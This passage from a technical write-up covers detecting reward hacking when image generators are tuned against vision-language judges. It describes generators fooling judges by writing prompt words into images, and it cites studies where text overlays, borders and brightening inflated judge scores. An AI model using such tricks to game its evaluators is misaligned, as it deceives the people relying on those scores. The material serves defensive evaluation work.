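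Asking the judge questions one at a time, rather than together, seems to add little. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), people answered 1,810 yes/no questions about 100 images from the untuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Three judges were about equally accurate whether they received the questions together or one at a time, and the largest difference was 1.7 points.

Another automated check is to ask the judge a question and its negation, such as "Are there three pigs?" and "Is the number of pigs something other than three?" For a consistent judge, the two probabilities of "yes" add up to about 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.7, the judge is biased towards "yes" regardless of the question. A rise in such contradictions after tuning would suggest that the generator is producing images on which this bias determines the judge's answer.

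Judges can also contradict themselves on images from the base generator, where tuning cannot be the cause. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" about 11 points more often than people did, and wrongly answered "yes" to about half of the questions whose correct answer was "no". A judge may also misread the negation, so the program should include a positive rewording, such as "How many pigs are there?" None of these checks can catch an image the judge gets wrong under every wording. We know of no test of rewording or negation on images from tuned generators.

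### Words written in the picture

The turtle picture described earlier, with its misspelled caption, suggests a more specific test. A program looks for words from the prompt written in the image, covers them and asks the judge the same question again.

Text-reading software can do the first step with little compute. *VISTAR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, compares the text in an image with the requested text by counting character edits and shared words. Its script takes under 50 milliseconds per image on one processor core. It predicted which of two images would win a comparison 82.5% of the time, against 76.1% for a vision-language model. The matching has to be loose because generators misspell words, sometimes by one edit ("sixx" for "six") and sometimes by four ("ttutttas" for "turtles"). Numerals should count as matches too.

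The program then fills the lettering with the average colour around it. As a control, it covers a patch of the same size elsewhere in the original image, because covering part of a picture can change the score by itself. The effect of the writing is

text effect = score with the control patch − score with the lettering covered

Suppose the prompt is "three pink pigs" and the judge's question is "Are there three pigs?" The scores below are invented.

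| Picture | Original | Control patch | Lettering covered | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pigs beside a sign reading "three pigs" | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Three pigs beside the same sign | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Three pigs, with the words across one of them | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The judge wrongly passed the first picture because of the sign. The second also contains unrequested writing, but the judge would have passed it without the writing. The third is a false alarm, because the mask hid a pig along with the words. Someone has to look at the flagged images to tell the first case from the third. The test should skip prompts that ask for lettering.

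Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, show why both the test and its control are needed. They edited generated images by hand and asked eight vision-language judges to score how well each matched its prompt. Writing the whole prompt on the image raised GPT-4o's average score by 7.5% to 44%, depending on the type of scene, and GPT-4.1's by 4% to 7%. Writing "Reference Image" instead slightly lowered GPT-4o's scores for every type of scene, so the increase depended on what the text said. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes reduced the effect only from 5.8% to 5.3%. Black borders, which add nothing to the picture, also raised that model's scores for indoor scenes by 17%.

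Masking the text in images has helped filter ordinary web images. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, examined 500 captioned images by hand and found that about a fifth matched their captions only through words in the picture. Their program covers the text, scores each image again with CLIP and discards the lower-scoring half. Models trained on the remaining images did better on standard tests than models trained on images chosen by CLIP score without masking. Nobody appears to have tried this on images from a generator tuned against a VQA judge.

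### Checks for known failures

Ban and colleagues built checks for failures they had already seen. They tuned FLUX.2-dev on both human preference scores and VQA checklists, then examined 205 cases in which the best version had failed. The generator repeatedly added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photographs when the prompt asked for a non-photographic style such as a drawing.

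Qwen3.6-27B judges whether an image is free of garbled text, which is visible without a comparison image. Drift is harder to judge from one image, so the model compares the tuned generator's image with one from the frozen base generator for the same prompt and picks the one that looks more photographic. It does this twice, with the images in opposite orders. The drift check applies only when the prompt names a non-photographic style.

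In training, a failed check acts as a veto on the preference score:

guarded preference = preference − veto × max(preference, 0)

where veto is 1 if a check fails and 0 otherwise. A preference score of +1.2 becomes 0, while −0.5 stays the same. Passing a check earns nothing. The table shows how often Gemini-3.5-flash preferred the tuned image to the base one, for training with either of two preference models.

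| Training | Arena's preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Checks as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Checks as an extra reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto applied to every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |

Adding the checks as a veto made no clear difference to overall preference, but adding them as a reward lowered it considerably. The checks may still have worked as intended, since clean lettering was the reason for 9% of the wins with them and 3% without them. Averaging the weights of the versions trained with and without checks raised the figure for Arena's model to 66.0%. But in public votes on Arena's leaderboard, the averaged model led the version without checks by only 12 points, which is within the margin of error. Each result also comes from a single training run.

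The veto leaves the VQA checklist reward untouched, so an image that fools the checklist keeps that part of its reward. It also pushes the generator towards garbled text that the check misses, because an image loses its preference reward only when the check detects such text. A team that wants a warning sign should therefore run the checks on saved checkpoints and keep them out of the reward. Even then, the checks may miss the same errors as the checklist, because the same model supplied both. The garbled-text question may also miss errors because "yes" means the image is clean and some judges lean towards "yes".

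### Comparing scores with reference images

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) update the reward model while tuning Stable Diffusion 3, using reference images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. When Stable Diffusion 3's images score higher on average than the references, their program treats this as a possible sign of reward hacking. It then trains the reward model to score the references high and the generated images low, and tuning continues with the updated reward.

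With PickScore as the reward, this method reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO tuning. Twelve experts compared images from the two versions and preferred the new method's for quality 70% of the time. Another version replaced the preference model with DINO, a general vision model, and a small classifier trained on top of it to tell reference images from generated ones. The experts preferred this version to the untuned generator on aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and its GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

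The DINO reward doesn't use the prompt, so a well-drawn picture of four pigs can score as high as one of three, even when the prompt asks for three. The higher GenEval score may therefore partly reflect clearer objects instead of better counting. Mao and colleagues did not test a VQA judge. Retraining one this way would treat even the generator's correct images as bad examples, so the judge might learn to reject the generator's style. Earlier measurements of the judge's error rates would also be out of date.

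Comparing a judge's pass rate on the tuned generator's images with its pass rate on reference images that people have already accepted can serve as a warning without any retraining. If the judge passes correct images more often than wrong ones, and its error rates are the same on both sets, it can't pass a larger share of a mixed set than of correct images alone. Suppose it passes 90% of the references and 95% of the tuned generator's images for the same prompts. Then either it passes wrong images more often than before, or the tuned generator's correct images are easier to recognise. This comparison can miss a serious problem, because the judge's false-pass rate can double long before its overall pass rate exceeds its pass rate on the references. With graded scores, the comparison can also warn too early. Mao and colleagues found that existing reward models gave low scores to many good reference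 images, so a generator might outscore the references without exploiting anything.

### Changes in how the images look

Brightness, colour and object size are even easier to measure. A large change in any of them is a reason to collect new labels, because the old ones are for pictures that look different, but it does not show that the judge makes more mistakes. Objects were smaller in Bhatnagar's tuned images than in the selected ones, yet the VQA judge passed correct images about equally often in both sets. A judge may also be fooled when brightness and colour hardly change, for example if the generator draws four pigs instead of three.

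A change in an image's look affects some judges more than others. Hwang and colleagues found that brightening pictures of animals raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 11%, while brightening outdoor scenes barely changed GPT-4.1's. A team could test its own judge by adjusting the tuned images to match the base generator's brightness and scoring them again. If the pass rate falls sharply, the brightness was affecting the verdicts. The team would still need human labels to tell whether the lost passes had been correct.

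### Why agreement can mislead

If several judges report the same improvement, the result looks well supported, but they may all be making the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models choosing the better of two written answers. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

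n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.206 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an average accuracy of 92% on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. Adding weaker open models made the errors more independent, but a majority vote of the larger group was slightly less accurate than the three strong models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the shared errors.

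Using judges with different designs doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of judge. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five leading models on pictures altered so that familiar things had unusual counts. The models were always right about the originals, but on the altered versions they were only 17% accurate and gave the usual count about three-quarters of the time. A group of such judges could unanimously pass a malformed object, and the three VQA judges in Bhatnagar's study all tended to pass selected images that were wrong.

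A judge may also favour output from its own model family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 photographs and score their own and one another's captions. Even after adjustment for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, all 12 favoured their own captions. Of the 12 scores that the four Qwen-based models gave one another, 9 were also above average. A weighted combination of five judges greatly reduced the self-preference and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o alone.

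Koyama and colleagues caution that their results do not directly show the same bias in visual question answering. One possible cause of the bias is that a language model gives high scores to text it would have been likely to write. This has no obvious equivalent when the model judges a picture from a separate image generator. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, GPT models had no substantial advantage on images made by GPT-4o. Choosing a held-out judge from another family is still an easy precaution, especially if the tuning judge's family also supplied the generator's captions or text encoder.

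### An order of use

At each saved checkpoint, a program can calculate the gap between the tuning judge's scores and a held-out judge's scores, and the share of images with words from the prompt written in them. Comparing two sets of images made with different seeds by the untuned generator shows how much these figures vary by chance. If the held-out judge is used in the reward or to choose a checkpoint, the generator will be optimized against it too.

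If either figure changes by more than chance would explain, the program can run the slower checks on that checkpoint: differently worded questions, masked lettering and comparisons with base images. Someone should then look at a few dozen of the flagged images. This is often enough to recognise a trick, such as the generator writing the answer on a sign, and to write a check for it.

People then label a random sample of images from the base and tuned generators, including images that no check flagged, to measure the judge's error rates. They can label flagged images as extra examples, but adding these to the random sample would distort the error rates. Images from the final generator need labels even if no automatic check ever changed, because the checks can miss a mistake that all the judges share.
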